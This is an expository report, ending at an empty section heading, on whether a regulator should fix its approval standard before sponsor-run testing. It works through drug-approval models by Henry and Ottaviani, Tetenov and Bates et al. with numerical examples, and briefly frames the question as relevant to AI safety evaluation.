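# Fixing the standard of evidence before testing: the regulator's problem and the evaluation of AI systems

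## What it means to fix an approval standard in advance

Many products need a public authority's approval before they can be sold, and the evidence usually comes from the company seeking approval. A drug company, for example, runs and pays for the clinical trials of its own drug, and a government agency reviews the results and decides whether to approve it. The agency can set the standard of evidence before the trials, or it can wait and judge the results when they arrive. Economists and statisticians have studied this choice mostly for drugs. The same choice now arises for advanced AI models, because the companies that build them do much of the safety testing themselves.

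The *sponsor* pays for the tests and gains from approval, and the *regulator* decides whether to approve the product. Their interests differ. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, assume that the sponsor earns the same profit from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The assumption about the sponsor is a simplification, since a company that sells a harmful drug may face lawsuits, but it explains why the regulator cannot just ask the sponsor whether the product works.

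### Beliefs, errors and promises

Before any test, the regulator has a *prior belief* about how likely the product is to be good. After the test, it has a *posterior belief*, which takes the result into account. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same terms in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance defines the prior and the posterior as probability distributions before and after a study, and Bayes' theorem as the rule for using the data to get from the prior to the posterior. If a product can only be good or bad, a single number describes each distribution, the probability that the product is good.

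The *break-even belief* is the value of that number at which approving and rejecting are worth the same to the regulator. A regulator that has to decide immediately approves if the number is above the break-even belief and rejects if it is below.

Classical statistics approaches the matter from the side of errors. A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that stands unless the data speak strongly enough against it. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, takes the null hypothesis to be that the product is one the regulator would be worse off accepting. To reject the null hypothesis is therefore to approve the product, which trips up many readers at first. The names of the two errors used here refer to the product:

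- A *false approval* is the approval of a bad product. Statisticians call it a type I error.
- A *false rejection* is the failure to approve a good one, a type II error. It includes the case of a good product whose sponsor gave up testing before the evidence was strong enough.

The *significance level*, α, is the tolerated probability that a product with no benefit passes the test. The *power* is the probability that a good product passes. Both take the product's quality as given. To find the probability that a product that has passed is good, the regulator also needs a prior probability that the product is good.

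Henry and Ottaviani write that the modern FDA can be seen as committing to a standard before research starts, for example "by defining the margin of error". Here the phrase means a tolerated probability of error, such as a 5 percent chance that a worthless drug passes. It has a different meaning in opinion polls, where a margin of three points is half the width of an interval around an estimate.

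The *approval standard* is the strength of evidence at which the regulator approves. The regulator can state it as a belief ("approve if the product is good with probability at least one half") or as an error rate ("approve if the result is significant at 5 percent"). *Commitment* means announcing the standard before testing and keeping to it even if the regulator later prefers a different decision. *Discretion* means waiting for the results and then making whatever decision looks best. A published standard is not a commitment if the regulator is free to ignore it. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give the example of an agency that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet every condition in it.

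### One product and one test

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.4. A good product passes the only test with probability 0.9, and a bad one passes with probability 0.3. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good product, loses 1 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting. It therefore breaks even on approval when it believes the product is good with probability one half.

Out of 100 such products, on average:

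| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Bad | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Of the 54 products that pass, 36 are good, so after a pass the regulator's belief that a product is good is 2/3. Of the 46 that fail, 4 are good, so after a failure the belief is about 0.09. The break-even belief lies between these values, so the regulator approves products that pass and rejects those that fail. Per 100 products, it gains 36 from the good ones it approves and loses 18 from the bad ones, for an expected value of 0.18 per product. Approving everything without a test would give −0.20, and approving nothing would give 0.

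The rule "approve after a pass" has a significance level of 0.3 and a power of 0.9. A third of the products it approves are bad. This share is close to the significance level only by coincidence. If the prior probability that a product is good were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the significance level would still be 0.3, but three quarters of the products that pass would be bad, and the regulator would do better to approve none of them.

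### Why a promise seems to add nothing

Now suppose that the test costs nothing and happens whatever the regulator does, and compare two regulators with the same prior and the same payoffs. Before the test, one announces a binding commitment to approve the product if and only if it passes. The other says nothing beforehand, updates its belief by Bayes' rule once it has the result, and picks the better action. Both approve the same products, and both get a payoff of 0.18.

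This does not depend on the numbers. A regulator that writes a complete rule in advance has to choose an action for each possible result, and the value of the rule is a sum with one term for each:

value of the rule = P(pass) × (value of the action after a pass) + P(fail) × (value of the action after a failure)

In the example, this sum is 0.54 × 1/3 + 0.46 × 0 = 0.18. The action chosen for a pass affects only the term for a pass, and its value there depends on what the regulator would believe after a pass. The regulator therefore maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately. A regulator with discretion does the same for whichever result it sees, so it chooses the same action. The argument is the same for a test with a thousand possible outcomes, where the sum has a thousand terms.

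Lim and Park call a way of choosing rules *dynamically consistent* if the decision-maker, after seeing the data, still wants to do what the best rule chosen in advance prescribes. Bayesian decisions have this property, an old result for which they cite James Berger's 1985 textbook on decision theory. In *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2022) apply this to researchers who write down their analysis before seeing the data. They conclude that a rational decision-maker who acts alone, and whose preferences stay the same over time, doesn't need such a plan.

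If anything, the equality overstates the value of the promise, because it holds only when the rule covers every possible result. Real trials produce results no one anticipated, such as an unexpected side effect in a few patients, and a regulator bound to an incomplete rule has to ignore them. The agency that rejected a drug despite its own published rule may have seen a result the rule didn't cover, in which case it was consistent all along and the rule was just incomplete.

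The result also makes the familiar 5 percent level look odd. Suppose the regulator in the example had to keep false approvals to 5 percent of bad products. If it knew only whether each product passed or failed, it could do so only by approving one in six of the products that pass, chosen at random. Power would fall from 0.9 to 0.15, and the expected value from 0.18 to 0.03. A regulator acting alone would want this only if it considered false approvals much worse than false rejections. Tetenov shows that if every false approval is K times as bad as a false rejection, then in some problems a cautious regulator would choose a significance level of 1/(K + 1), so a level of 5 percent implies K = 19 and a level of 1 percent implies K = 99. If the harm from an error also grows with how good or bad the product is, the implied ratios rise to 102 and 970. Some decisions may warrant ratios like these,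 but they are hard to defend as a general rule. Tetenov concludes that fixed error rates make better sense as a move in a game against sponsors than as one person's response to uncertainty.

### What could make a promise worth something

A regulator can benefit from binding itself to a standard only if doing so changes what someone else does or keeps the regulator from making a choice it would regret.

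Regret can break the equality between commitment and discretion, which holds only if the regulator's payoffs stay the same. Suppose that, once a product has passed and approval is close, the regulator begins to dread the blame for a false approval and counts it as worse than −2. At a belief of 2/3 it now prefers to reject. Judged by its original payoffs, it loses the whole 0.18, which a binding promise would have preserved. Kasy and Spiess mention this kind of inconsistency as a separate argument for advance plans, with present bias (giving too much weight to the immediate moment) as their example, but do not pursue it. How often real regulators shift in this way is an empirical question that can't be answered from the model.

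Regret can also arise with fixed payoffs if the regulator does not choose its rule by Bayesian reasoning. Many econometricians prefer rules that need no prior. Under one popular criterion, *minimax regret*, the regulator calculates how far each rule falls short of what a fully informed regulator would get under each possible truth, then chooses the rule whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the running example, approving after every pass falls short by 0.1 if the product is good and by 0.3 if it is bad. Approving with probability 5/6 after a pass, and never after a failure, falls short by 0.25 in both cases. No other rule has a smaller worst shortfall, so the minimax-regret regulator announces this one.

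If the product passes but the lot comes up "reject", the regulator may not want to follow it. If the regulator thinks, on reflection, that the product had a 0.4 chance of being good before the test, its belief is now 2/3 and it wants to approve. Lim and Park prove that the action a minimax rule prescribes is also the best action for someone who started from the *least favourable prior*, the prior under which the decision problem is hardest, and updated it. In the example that prior is 0.25, which a pass raises to exactly one half, the break-even belief. A regulator that finds 0.25 too pessimistic has no reason to follow the lot. It can bind itself beforehand, or it can choose rules by a criterion that avoids this problem. Lim and Park propose two classes of such criteria. Their argument concerns how regulators ought to choose rules and does not change the Bayesian result.

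Public rules also have benefits that these models leave out. Recht (2025), in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, uses the term "ex ante policy" for statistical rules that an authority fixes before anyone collects data, including both significance tests and Bayesian decision rules. He argues that such rules have value beyond their statistical guarantees because they make decisions transparent, let people hold the authority to account, and allow anyone who wants a stricter standard to propose one and argue for it openly. This seems right, and it matters more than its omission from the models suggests. If a lone Bayesian regulator loses nothing by adopting a complete rule, even a modest gain in accountability would be enough to favour announcing it. However, this argument gives no guidance on how strict the standard should be.

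The example assumed that the test would happen, and it fixed the chance that a product is good at 0.4 and the chance that a bad one passes at 0.3. In reality, these depend partly on what sponsors do, and sponsors respond to what they expect the regulator to do. A promised standard can lead a sponsor to test for longer before giving up, as in Henry and Ottaviani, and it can keep sponsors from submitting products they know to be bad, as Tetenov (2016) shows in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. It can also take away the sponsor's freedom to choose the analysis after seeing the data, the problem Kasy and Spiess study.

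## How a promised standard gets more testing done

In the example of one product and one test, the test was free and happened whatever the regulator did. Real sponsors pay for their trials and can stop whenever they like. A sponsor that expects the regulator to want a lot of evidence may stop early or never start. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this and find that the regulator should promise to approve on less evidence than it will want once testing is under way.

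### Wald's single statistician

The model grows out of a problem with only one person, a statistician who has to choose between two actions and can buy evidence one piece at a time. She needs to know when to stop. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) gave the rule that she should keep adding cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide. How strong it has to be depends on the risks of a wrong decision that she can tolerate, and Wald left that choice to her. Henry and Ottaviani build on his longer article of the same year, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests of two simple hypotheses with the same error probabilities, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

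The rule sets two thresholds for the statistician's belief that the product is good, a lower one, s, and an upper one, S. She keeps testing while her belief is between them, approves when it reaches S, and rejects when it falls to s. With the running example's pass rates of 0.9 for a good product and 0.3 for a bad one, each pass multiplies the odds that the product is good by three, and each failure divides them by seven. Starting from odds of 2 to 3 (a belief of 0.4), one pass brings them to 2 to 1 (0.67) and two passes to 6 to 1 (0.86).

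The thresholds don't change during testing. Money already spent can't be recovered, and past results matter only through the belief they produced, so a statistician whose belief is 0.7 after two tests faces the same choice as one whose belief is 0.7 after twenty. She tests while her belief is in the middle range because another result could still change her decision. When her belief is near 0 or 1, another test isn't worth its price because the result almost certainly wouldn't change her decision.

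Henry and Ottaviani let the evidence arrive as a continuous stream instead of in separate tests. The stream is a Wiener process, a path that moves at random but drifts upward at rate μ if the product is good and downward at the same rate if it is bad. If ρ² is the variance of the noise and x the evidence accumulated so far, then

log odds now = log odds at the start + (2μ/ρ²) × x

The belief therefore moves quickly when the signal is strong relative to the noise. Because it moves without jumps, testing stops exactly at s or S, which makes the mathematics much easier.

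### Splitting the statistician in two

Two different parties now choose the two thresholds. The sponsor runs the tests, pays c per unit of time, and chooses the abandonment point s. The regulator chooses the approval standard S and pays nothing for the tests. If the product is approved, the sponsor earns a profit of v whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains G from a good product and loses L from a bad one. If it is rejected, both get zero. The sponsor and regulator share the same prior, see every result, and discount future payoffs at rate r.

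The regulator's break-even belief, written q̂, solves

q̂ × G − (1 − q̂) × L = 0, so q̂ = L / (G + L)

In the running example, the gain and the loss are both 1, so q̂ is one half. If the loss were 1.5 times the gain, q̂ would be 0.6.

The sponsor's expected payoff, at whatever belief it currently holds, is

Ψ × v − (1 − Ψ − ψ) × c/r

Here Ψ is the present value of one dollar that the sponsor collects when the belief reaches S, provided it hasn't fallen to s first. Similarly, ψ is the present value of one dollar collected when the belief reaches s, provided it hasn't reached S first. The term c/r is the present value of the cost of testing forever. Since testing stops at one threshold or the other, the sponsor pays only the fraction of this cost given in brackets.

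Lowering s a little gives the product a slightly better chance of recovering and reaching S, and it also means paying for more testing. The sponsor has chosen s correctly when the two effects balance:

(−∂Ψ/∂s) × v = (∂ψ/∂s + ∂Ψ/∂s) × c/r

The left side is the extra chance of approval times the profit, and the right side is the extra cost. Solving for s gives the sponsor's *best reply*, s = b(S), the abandonment point that is best for the sponsor when the approval standard is S.

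The sponsor's best reply, the belief s at which it gives up, rises with the approval standard S. Consider a sponsor whose belief q that its product is good has fallen to 0.25, and who plans to give up at s = 0.1. Under Bayes' rule the expected change in belief is always zero, so the chance of reaching S before falling to s is (q − s)/(S − s). If the regulator approves at 0.5, that chance is 0.15/0.4, or about 38 percent. If the regulator approves at 0.9, it is 0.15/0.8, or about 19 percent. Reaching the higher standard also takes longer, so testing costs more, while the reward for approval stays the same. The sponsor therefore gives up at a higher belief and abandons more products that are in fact good.

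Some laboratory evidence from a different game is consistent with this. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012), in *Information gatekeepers*, studied two opponents who each pay for public information to sway a decision maker. In theory, when information becomes more expensive for one player, that player should buy less and the opponent should buy more. The subjects behaved close to the theory, with relatively few mistakes (15 percent), and bought too much information more often than too little. Henry and Ottaviani cite the experiment as support for the idea that demanding more evidence for approval makes a company give up sooner when results are poor. If drug companies also tend to carry on too long, a strict standard would discourage them somewhat less than the model implies.

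The regulator's expected payoff is simpler, because it has no testing bill:

Ψ × [S × G − (1 − S) × L]

The bracket is the value of approving at belief S, and Ψ discounts it for delay and for the chance that the sponsor gives up first. A higher S makes each approval safer, but it also delays approval and makes it less likely. For a given abandonment point s, the regulator's best reply, S = B(s), is the standard that best balances these effects.

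### Three arrangements

Henry and Ottaviani use these two best replies to compare three ways of organizing approval.

The first arrangement lets the sponsor make a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. The regulator's refusal is final, so it accepts whenever approval is no worse than rejection. The sponsor therefore tests until the belief either reaches q̂, when it applies at once, or falls to b(q̂), when it gives up. Henry and Ottaviani see the early American drug market this way. From 1905 a council of the American Medical Association could refuse to endorse a drug, but it could not ask the company for more research.

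Under discretion, or "no commitment" in the paper's terms, the regulator can answer a request by waiting for more evidence. At q̂, approval is worth exactly zero to the regulator, so it loses nothing by waiting, and further results may turn out well. It therefore sets a standard above q̂, but doesn't wait for certainty because delay postpones the benefit of a good product. The regulator's best reply falls as s rises, because when the sponsor is close to giving up, further testing may well end with a product worth approving being abandoned. The outcome is the pair of thresholds at which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. There is only one such pair, because the sponsor's best reply rises with the regulator's standard while the regulator's falls with s. The historical counterpart is the 1938 law that let the FDA ask for further evidence when a company's data did not satisfy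 it.

Under commitment, the regulator announces S before testing starts. It knows the sponsor will respond with b(S), so it picks the S that gives the best result given that response. Henry and Ottaviani associate this arrangement with the 1962 drug law amendments.

They prove that the approval standard is lowest with a single request, higher under commitment and highest under discretion. The abandonment points come in the same order, because a sponsor facing a higher standard gives up sooner.

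To give a sense of the sizes involved, this report solves Henry and Ottaviani's equations for one illustrative set of values. As in the running example, the regulator has a prior of 0.4 and a gain and a loss of 1. Approval is worth 10 to the sponsor, testing costs it 2 a year, and both sides discount at 5 percent a year. A year of testing shifts the log odds by 1 on average, upward for a good product and downward for a bad one. The two sides' payoffs can't be added together because they are in different units, for example millions of dollars for the sponsor and some measure of public health for the regulator.

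| | Sponsor gives up at | Regulator approves at | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Value to regulator | Value to sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.08 | 0.50 | 95% | 64% | 0 | 6.7 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.82 | 72% | 11% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| Discretion | 0.28 | 0.94 | 43% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The regulator with discretion approves hardly any bad products. It also loses more than half of the good ones, mostly because sponsors abandon them before they reach 0.94, rather than because the regulator rejects them. Someone who looked only at the products that reached approval would therefore think this regulator was doing very well.

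The results in the single-request row are close to a known limit, the case where testing is free and instantaneous. In that case, the sponsor would get all the good products and two thirds of the bad ones approved. Henry and Ottaviani show that the sponsor does as well in this limit as it would if it could design any test it liked, a case Kamenica and Gentzkow solved in 2011. The regulator gains nothing, because it approves products only at the belief where it breaks even.

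### Why the regulator promises less than it will want

A regulator free to announce any standard chooses a lower one than it would apply without an announcement, because two effects differ in size.

If the regulator cuts the standard from 0.94 to 0.90 in the table's discretionary outcome, and the sponsor doesn't react and still gives up at 0.28, the value to the regulator falls only from 0.148 to 0.146. The loss is small because 0.94 was already the best reply to that sponsor, and the value changes very little near its maximum. Henry and Ottaviani call this loss *second-order*, meaning that if the cut is small, halving it reduces the loss to about a quarter.

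But the sponsor does react. With an easier standard ahead, it now keeps testing until the belief falls to 0.23, and the value to the regulator rises to 0.189. This gain is *first-order*, roughly proportional to the cut in the standard. The sponsor chose its abandonment point to balance its own profit against its own costs, but the regulator pays none of those costs and would prefer that the sponsor never give up. The abandonment point is therefore far from the regulator's optimum, so even a small shift in it matters to the regulator. For a small enough cut, a first-order gain always exceeds a second-order loss. The regulator keeps cutting until the marginal gain equals the marginal loss, which in this case happens at a standard of 0.82.

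Henry and Ottaviani show that the best standard to promise rises with the prior, from the break-even belief up to the discretionary level. A product that looks promising from the start will probably reach the standard anyway, so a low standard has a larger downside for the regulator and does less to encourage testing. When the prior is below b(q̂), here 0.08, no promise the regulator would want to make can get the sponsor to test. When it is above the discretionary standard, the regulator approves without testing. In between, commitment also leads to tests of products that would otherwise get none. The sponsor in the table would test any product with a prior above 0.08 if the regulator made the best promise, but only those above 0.28 under discretion.

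Part (a) of Henry and Ottaviani's Proposition 5 shows that both the regulator and the sponsor gain from the promise. The regulator could always promise the discretionary standard, so if it chooses another, it must prefer the result. The sponsor faces a lower standard, so it would win approval more often and sooner even if it kept its old plan for giving up, and adjusting the plan can only help it. This doesn't settle whether the promise is also best for society once the sponsor's costs count, and under some conditions the best promise is stricter than the discretionary standard. The assumptions matter too. In a 2014 version of the paper, Henry and Ottaviani focused on sponsors who persist too long with unpromising products, and the regulator could gain from discouraging them.

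The weakness of the promise is that the regulator has a reason to break it once the standard is met. Suppose the belief has climbed to 0.82 and the regulator is due to approve. Approval is then worth 0.63 to the regulator. If it could break its promise and hold out for 0.94, the expected value would be 0.68, because the sponsor is now close enough to its profit to keep paying for tests. The low standard has already kept the sponsor testing through discouraging results, and the regulator would now like the extra evidence too.

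This is a failure of dynamic consistency, the property that Lim and Park discuss, and it occurs even though the regulator follows Bayes' rule and its payoffs never change. In the earlier argument that a promise adds nothing, the probability of each test result was fixed. Here the regulator's decision rule affects those probabilities because it determines how long the sponsor tests. The regulator has to consider this effect before testing starts, but once testing is over the rule can no longer change the results, so the regulator considers only the decision it has to make.

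### Two tests at a cost of 4

The same conflict appears in a smaller example, also invented for this text, that can be worked out by hand. The product is the one from the running example, with a prior of 0.4 and pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3, but the sponsor can now run up to two tests. Each test costs the sponsor 4, and approval is worth 10 to it. Payoffs are not discounted over time.

Suppose the product has passed once. The regulator's belief that it is good is 2/3, and immediate approval is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33 to the regulator. If the regulator asks for a second test, the product passes again with probability 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. The belief then rises to 0.86 and the regulator approves. If the product fails, the belief drops to 0.22 and the regulator rejects. Asking for the second test is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, where 0.6 is the chance of approving a good product and 0.1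 the chance of approving a bad one. This is more than 0.33, so a regulator with discretion asks for the second test.

The sponsor will comply if it comes to that. A second test costs 4 and brings in 10 with probability 0.7, an expected profit of 3. The 4 it spent on the first test is gone either way. But the sponsor can work all this out before it spends anything. It would pay 4 for the first test and have a 0.54 chance of reaching the point where its prospects are worth 3:

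−4 + 0.54 × 3 = −2.38

It never starts. There is no test, the regulator rejects the product at its prior of 0.4, and both sides get zero.

Now suppose the regulator promises to approve once the belief reaches 2/3, which requires a pass on the first test. A failure followed by a pass leaves the belief at 0.22, too low for approval. The sponsor expects a payoff of 0.54 × 10 − 4 = 1.4, so it runs the test. The regulator gets 0.18, as it did when the single test was free. It would get more from two tests, but it has no way to make anyone else run them.

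A single take-it-or-leave-it request would give the same result here. With only two tests, the belief jumps from 0.4 past the break-even level to 2/3, so the lowest standard the regulator would accept is the same as the one it promises. In the continuous model the two standards differ.

How much the promise is worth depends on the cost of a test. Call it c. Under discretion the sponsor starts only if

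−c + 0.54 × (7 − c) ≥ 0

where 7 is the expected revenue after a first pass. This holds for costs up to about 2.45. Under the promise it starts if 5.4 − c is at least zero, so for costs up to 5.4.

| Cost of a test | Value to regulator under discretion | Value to regulator with the lenient promise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.45 | 0.27 (two tests) | 0.18 (one test) |
| Between 2.45 and 5.4 | 0 (no test) | 0.18 (one test) |
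| Above 5.4 | 0 (no test) | 0 (no test) |

The promise of leniency helps only in the middle range of testing costs. When tests are cheap, the sponsor would have run both anyway, and the promise reduces the regulator's value by a third. When they are very expensive, even the easier standard isn't enough. A regulator using such a promise therefore has to know roughly what testing costs the sponsor and what approval is worth to it. The sponsor has an incentive to exaggerate the cost and understate the value of approval. Henry and Ottaviani avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator knows both.

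Even at a cost of 4, the regulator does not need to approve after every first pass. It could promise to approve after a first pass with probability 0.63 and to ask for a second test otherwise. The sponsor would then just break even, and the value to the regulator would rise from 0.18 to 0.21. The regulator therefore needs to relax its standard only enough to get the sponsor to start testing. A public lottery over drug approvals is hard to imagine, but the continuous model does not need one, because the regulator can set the standard at any level.

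A subsidy could also persuade the sponsor to test. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes a protocol in which the regulator commits to paying a fraction of the sponsor's total testing costs and decides after each trial whether to approve or ask for another. In the two-test example, a subsidy of about 39 percent would reduce the sponsor's own cost to 2.45 per test. The regulator would then get both tests, worth 0.27 to it, without lowering its standard. The subsidy would cost 2.38 on average, exactly the loss that had deterred the sponsor from testing.

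### Is discretion so bad, and can a regulator keep its word?

The case for the promise rests on a pessimistic view of discretion, in which the sponsor always gives in when the regulator asks for more evidence. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, trace this to Henry and Ottaviani's assumption that the sponsor can test or abandon the product but can't pause. They argue that if the sponsor could stop testing and keep its application alive, discretion would have many possible outcomes instead of one, and some would be much better for the sponsor.

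The two-test example shows why, if we add a small cost of delay. Suppose that after a first pass the regulator expects the sponsor to run no further test. Waiting is then pointless, so the regulator approves and gets its 0.33, and the sponsor was right not to test again. Suppose instead that the regulator expects the sponsor to run the second test. It waits, and the sponsor's best course is to run that test for an expected profit of 3. Either expectation, once held, turns out to be correct. If the first one prevails, the sponsor foresees approval after a single pass and starts testing, and the regulator gets its 0.18 without having promised anything.

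This weakens the result for real regulators more than its place in a footnote suggests, because companies do sometimes leave an application idle. There is still a case for a promise, because several outcomes are possible, and a sponsor deciding whether to spend its first 4 has to guess which one it will face unless the regulator has announced a standard that the sponsor believes.

Why should it, if the regulator will later want to back out? McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, points to repeated dealings. The FDA considers a large number of drugs. If it broke its word on one of them, sponsors could respond by expecting the worst on all the later ones, and the agency would lose far more testing than it gained from one extra trial. McClellan concludes that keeping to an agreed rule should be fairly easy for such an agency. (The best rule in that paper is more elaborate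 than a fixed standard, since the regulator lowers it as the evidence worsens.)

The argument is plausible for a regulator that regularly reviews similar products, but much less so for one that sees a few cases a year, each unlike the last. It also depends on sponsors being able to recognise a broken promise. A request for one more trial may be a breach, or it may be a fair response to a side effect that the published rule never mentioned. If outsiders can't tell which it is, a regulator can break its promise with few consequences, and sponsors who understand this will trust the promise less from the start.

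## How a fixed error rate keeps bad products from being submitted

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the sponsor knows no more about its product than the regulator does, and the regulator's problem is to keep the sponsor testing. Real sponsors often know more. By the time a drug company pays for its final trials, it has seen earlier research results and may already suspect that the drug doesn't work. But a useless drug can pass by luck, so if approval is worth enough, the company may pay for the trial anyway. The regulator can deter such a company by announcing a strict enough significance level in advance. How strict it must be depends on what the trial costs and what approval is worth.

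### The deterrent level

In the model that Tetenov published in 2016, the sponsor knows exactly how good its product is and the regulator doesn't. The regulator first commits to a test. The sponsor then decides whether to pay c for a trial, which it can't recover whatever the result. Approval is worth b to the sponsor. A product with no benefit passes with probability α, the significance level, so testing one brings an expected profit of

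α × b − c

The expected profit from testing a useless product is negative if α is below the *deterrent level* c/b, which is the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. Harmful products pass even less often than useless ones, so their sponsors don't run trials either. Beneficial products pass more often, and their sponsors can expect to profit from a trial.

In the running example, with a test that costs 4 and approval worth 10, the deterrent level is 0.4. A bad product passes with probability 0.3, so a sponsor that knew its product was bad would expect to earn 3, less than the cost of the test. A sponsor with a good product would expect to earn 9. If sponsors know whether their products are good, only the 40 good products out of 100 go into testing, and the regulator approves 36 of them. It approves no bad products, even with a significance level as loose as 0.3, because none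 are submitted. The value to the regulator is 0.36 per product, twice what it was when every product took the same test.

Repeating the trial doesn't make a bad product profitable to test. Ten trials cost ten times as much as one, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most ten times α, so if one trial loses money on average, ten do as well. A sponsor whose good product failed its first trial by chance may well find a second worthwhile.

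In his lecture slides on the model, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) estimates the deterrent level for drugs. The average Phase III trial, the last and most expensive stage before approval, cost $119.2 million. He uses $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, as the profit because an earlier study of drug sales found that average profits roughly equal average research spending. The deterrent level is then 119.2/802, or 14.9 percent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales sell 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers their deterrent level to 2.7 percent.

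These figures are rough. An approved drug that doesn't work would probably earn less than the average drug, since doctors and insurers may notice. That would raise the deterrent level. But a company hoping for a lucky result would run a cheaper trial than average, which would lower it.

Differences in trial cost and profit between drugs are a bigger problem for a regulator that applies one significance level to all of them. A 5 percent level is stricter than necessary for the average drug and too loose for a best-seller. For a rare disease, the profit may be so small that even a company with a good drug can't expect to recover the cost of a trial. Tetenov suggests that a regulator tied to a conventional level can adjust the cost and the profit instead. He interprets the US Orphan Drug Act this way, since it tried to make trials cheaper and approval more profitable for rare-disease drugs.

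### Protection when the regulator has no prior

Fixed error rates seemed odd for a regulator acting alone, but deterrence gives a reason for them. Suppose the regulator has no idea how many of the products that sponsors might submit are bad. In the worst case all of them are, and the regulator's best possible payoff is zero. If sponsors ran trials whatever the regulator did, it could guarantee at least zero only by rejecting everything. If it instead sets the error rate low enough to deter sponsors of bad products, it can keep that guarantee and still approve good products, because in the worst case no sponsor submits anything.

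Tetenov proves that no other error rate works as well. A stricter one rejects more good products and gives no extra protection, since bad products already aren't being submitted. A looser one makes it profitable to test some harmful products.

Whether the regulator should plan for the worst case depends on how many bad products there might be. Tetenov argues that the supply is close to unlimited, since anyone could think up thousands of worthless education reforms, and people would do so if testing them paid. The regulator can't check this in its own records, because the sponsors it deters never submit anything. If nearly everything submitted turns out to be good, the regulator may conclude that its standard is needlessly strict, when the standard is the reason so few bad products are submitted.

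If products range continuously from very harmful to very beneficial, a regulator that does have a prior would always set a looser level than c/b, as Tetenov proves. When the regulator loosens the level slightly from c/b, the only additional products submitted are slightly harmful. There are few of them and each does little harm, so the loss is second-order, while the better chance of approval for every good product is a first-order gain. Tetenov also proves that the regulator's chosen level moves closer to c/b as it becomes more pessimistic about the supply. The argument requires a continuous range because if all bad products were equally harmful, any level looser than c/b would lead to all of them being submitted, and a regulator facing many of them would do better to keep the level at c/b.

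### The same test at two different profits

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much depends on the profit. A trial costs $10 million. A bad drug has a 5 percent chance of passing and a good one has an 80 percent chance. There are 20 bad drugs for every good one.

| | Approval worth $100 million | Approval worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
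| Deterrent level | 10% | 1% |
| Expected profit from testing a bad drug | −$5 million | $40 million |
| Expected profit from testing a good drug | $70 million | $790 million |
| Bad drugs tested per good one | 0 | 20 |
| Share of approved drugs that are bad | 0 | 56% |

With the larger profit, the 20 bad drugs produce one approval on average and the good one produces 0.8, so 56 percent of the approvals (1/1.8) are bad. Someone who knew only the test's error rates couldn't tell which column applied.

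The regulator can restore deterrence by tightening the test. If a bad drug passes with probability 0.5 percent, a company again expects to lose $5 million by testing one. But the stricter test also rejects more good drugs. If the trial stays the same size and its results follow a normal distribution, the power of a one-sided test falls from 80 percent to about 46 percent. A company with $1 billion at stake can afford a larger trial to recover some of that power, so the loss should be smaller for the drugs that need the strictest level.

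### A licence that grows with the evidence

The regulator has to know the profit from approval to use the deterrent level, and the sponsor would rather understate that profit. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the choice between approval and rejection with a licence to earn profits up to a cap that depends on the strength of the evidence.

An *e-value* measures the evidence that a product is good. It is a number calculated from the trial data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. It can be thought of as the payout on a one-dollar bet that the product is good, which makes no money on average if the product is bad. In the running example, one e-value is the probability of the result for a good product divided by its probability for a bad one. A pass gives 0.9/0.3 = 3 and a failure gives 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so the average for a bad product is 0.3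 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1.

Under the contract, the sponsor proposes a formula for its profit cap, and the regulator accepts any formula that amounts to an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial. The sponsor then pays for the trial, and the data determine the cap. If the trial costs $10 million, the e-value above caps profit at $30 million after a pass and $1.4 million after a failure, before subtracting the cost of the trial. A bad product earns its sponsor $10 million on average, which is what the trial cost, while a good one earns $27.1 million. The sponsor can also stake its licence on further tests. If it has a cap of $30 million and spends another $10 million, a second pass would triple the combined $40 million to $120 million, and a failure would cut it to $5.7 million.

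Bates and colleagues prove that a set of contracts protects the regulator in the worst case if and only if no contract in it lets a sponsor profit from a bad product. These are exactly the contracts built from e-values, and the regulator attracts the most sponsors with good products by offering all of them. The paper also shows that a sponsor who knows the market can yield at most R would pick a contract with a cap of R if the data pass a cut-off and zero if they don't. The cut-off is set so that a bad product passes with probability c/R. This is the same level as Tetenov's, but here the sponsor chooses it, so the regulator doesn't need to know R.

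The regulator still has to know what the trial cost and enforce a cap on profits, which the FDA does not do. The cap would rarely hold back a good drug, since e-values grow exponentially with the number of patients. For a drug that improves the outcome by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 200 patients are typically enough to allow a profit of fifty times the trial's cost. But capping a medicine's profits according to a test statistic would be a large political step. The contract is perhaps more useful for checking whether an ordinary standard deters anyone.

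### A placebo at the FDA

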